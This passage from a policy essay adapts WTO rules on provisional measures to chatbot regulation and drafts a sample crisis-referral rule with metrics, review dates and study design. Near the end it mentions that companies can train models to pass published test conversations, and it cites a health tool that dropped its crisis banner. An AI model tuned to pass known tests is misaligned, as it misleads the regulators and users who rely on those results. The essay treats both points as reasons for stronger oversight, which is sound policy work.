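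3. it seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk;
4. it reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

A country that fails any one of these requirements breaks the treaty. In a 1999 ruling on a dispute with the United States over fruit, the WTO's Appellate Body found that Japan had failed two. Japan expected exporters to show that a pest treatment worked on each variety separately, so success on one kind of apple didn't count for another. The Appellate Body found that the information Japan had collected didn't address whether varieties differed in a way that affected the treatment. It also found that Japan hadn't reviewed the rule in time, although the missing evidence was fairly easy to get.

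Chatbot rules risk the first of those failings. California will collect the number of crisis referrals, but regulators can't tell from that number whether the referrals help anyone. A provisional rule should state the question its review must answer and require the data needed to answer it.

Article 5.7 is weaker on timing. What counts as a reasonable period for review depends on the case, and a rule can persist until another country complains. Chatbot users have no equivalent way to force a review. Even with a trial under way, the varenicline warning stayed in place for seven years. A fixed expiry date would force a decision, but it would also reward a company that stalled the research until the rule ran out. The default at expiry should therefore depend on who is responsible for the missing evidence. The rule should continue if companies withheld the data, but lapse if the regulator never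 commissioned the study.

The treaty also forbids measures that restrict trade more than necessary. A challenger has to point to an alternative that is feasible, significantly less restrictive and equally protective. Reviews of chatbot rules could use the same test, so that a company couldn't overturn a rule by proposing a lighter one that protects users less.

### A sample rule for crisis referral

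The numbers in this draft are illustrative, and a legislature would have to set its own.

| Part | Provision |
| --- | --- |
| Evidence that starts the rule | Independent tests show that widely used chatbots fail to refer users who state a suicide plan |
| Trigger in a conversation | The user states a wish to die, a suicide plan or recent self-harm, or confirms one when the chatbot asks |
| Duty | The next reply gives a working local crisis contact, and the chatbot doesn't end the conversation for that reason alone |
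| Metric | A referral in at least 95% of test conversations that contain the trigger, and in no more than 1 in 1,000 that don't |
| Study | Companies with no referral system introduce one over 12 weeks, starting with all minors and a random half of adults |
| Review date | Independent results after 12 months; a public decision by month 18 |
| Tighten | If referrals help but companies miss the metric, add outside audits and fines |
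| Loosen | If a company meets the metric for a year, test it yearly instead of quarterly |
| Repeal | The study rules out a rise of one percentage point in the share of users who speak to another person within a day, or finds that referrals make users worse |

The first row is already true, because OpenAI's health tool stopped showing its crisis banner when researchers added normal laboratory results. The cost is low, so the threshold formula requires only a modest probability of benefit.

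The limit on false alarms has to be strict because, as in the earlier example of children's messages, even a small error rate produces many of them. With 800 million weekly users, a 2% rate would mean about 16 million people wrongly received a crisis message, and a 0.1% rate would mean 800,000 did. By the rule of three, a tester would need 3,000 ordinary conversations without a false alarm to be confident of meeting the 0.1% limit.

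A regulator could start by testing chatbots with VERA-MH, an open-source program that checks how they detect and respond to suicide risk. Bentley (2026) found an earlier version reliable, but the updated version still needs outside validation. The regulator should also keep some test conversations secret, because companies can train a model to pass the published ones.

The study is the most uncomfortable part because half the adult users at some companies would wait up to 12 weeks to see a crisis number that the others see from the start. They would lose nothing they have now, and independent monitors could stop the study early. A regulator that still finds this unacceptable could compare two kinds of referral instead. It would learn which one works better, but not whether either works better than no referral, so it would give up the main ground for repeal.

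If 20% of users would speak to somebody anyway, detecting a rise to 21% takes about 26,000 answers in each group. A company with 10 million weekly users would see roughly 15,000 eligible people a week. If a third of them answered a question the next day, the study would take about ten weeks, or longer if the same people kept returning. The people a referral drives away are the least likely to answer, so the researchers would also have to compare how many people in each group never came back, and check emergency records for those people.
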